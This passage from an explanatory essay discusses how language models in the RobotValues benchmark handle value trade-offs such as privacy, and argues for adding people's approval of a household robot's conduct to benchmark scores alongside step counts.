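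When Han and colleagues asked ten models to choose the most appropriate action, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. Many people would also dry the floor first, so this isn't a mistake in itself. But Alice cares about privacy when Bob opens her drawer, and a robot that ranks privacy low by default needs to be able to change that ranking when she tells it to.

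The models were poor at changing their default choice to serve a different value. When Han and colleagues asked for an action that served a particular value, the models chose correctly 65% to 80% of the time if their default already served it, but only 13% to 25% of the time if it didn't. Random guessing would have scored about 20%. Extra training on the benchmark raised one model's accuracy in the conflicting cases from 18% to 78%, so the weakness seems fixable. The models were mostly small ones that robotics researchers use, with 2 to 8 billion parameters where the name gives a size, and larger models may follow such instructions better.

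The labels in RobotValues come mainly from other AI models. Language models generated the scenes from the age, health, household and country of real respondents to an international survey. They then generated reactions for the people in each scene and inferred from these which value each action served. Two of the researchers checked samples of about 100 at each stage and mostly agreed with the automatic filters. The benchmark covers 64 countries, but the survey respondents never saw the scenes, so it doesn't record whether anyone in those countries actually approved of the actions.

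### Should benchmarks leave endorsement out?

There are reasonable arguments for leaving endorsement out of benchmarks. The simplest is that reviewing episodes takes many hours, while counting steps takes almost no time. Each Watch-And-Help test set produces 500 episodes per helper. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each, that comes to nearly 17 hours, and the review must be repeated whenever a developer changes the helper.

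Researchers can review a random sample instead of every episode. If Alice, or a group of people like her, judged 50 episodes and rejected 10, the estimated rejection rate would be 20%, give or take about 11 percentage points. Judging them would take less than two hours. A sample that size is enough to identify a helper whose conduct people reject half the time, but too small to rank two nearly equal helpers. Larger human reviews are also possible when each item is simple. One of the RobotValues researchers checked roughly 10,000 images in about 30 hours.

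Another argument for leaving approval out of the score, that it is subjective, also applies to choosing the goal. Everyone can agree on whether there are two plates on the table, but somebody had to decide that two plates were the goal and that open cabinets didn't matter. Leaving approval out amounts to assuming that people don't care how a robot works. Disagreement can also be informative. If half the people who see a recording object to what the robot did, a developer has learned that it shouldn't act this way in a new home without asking.

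The hardest objection to answer is that people's judgements are difficult to reproduce. Another laboratory can't recruit the same people in the same mood, whereas it can rerun a simulation exactly. Publishing the recordings and judgements lets others check the original result, but a new robot will behave differently, so people will have to judge it separately. Asking the same people twice would at least show how stable their answers are.

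A partial answer is to collect people's wishes first and turn them into fixed checks. A researcher could ask 50 people for their household rules, then test every helper against each list. HomeLoop already runs this kind of check on actions as well as outcomes, but its designers wrote the rules. The results would be as repeatable as a step count and would reflect what residents had asked for. Developers might then train their robots to satisfy the lists and nothing more, so showing some recordings to people would still be worthwhile.

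Bob's second evening would fail checks of this kind if Alice had listed her bedroom drawers as private or asked for a clear kitchen floor. The checks would miss the place settings unless she had thought to mention that she likes arranging them.
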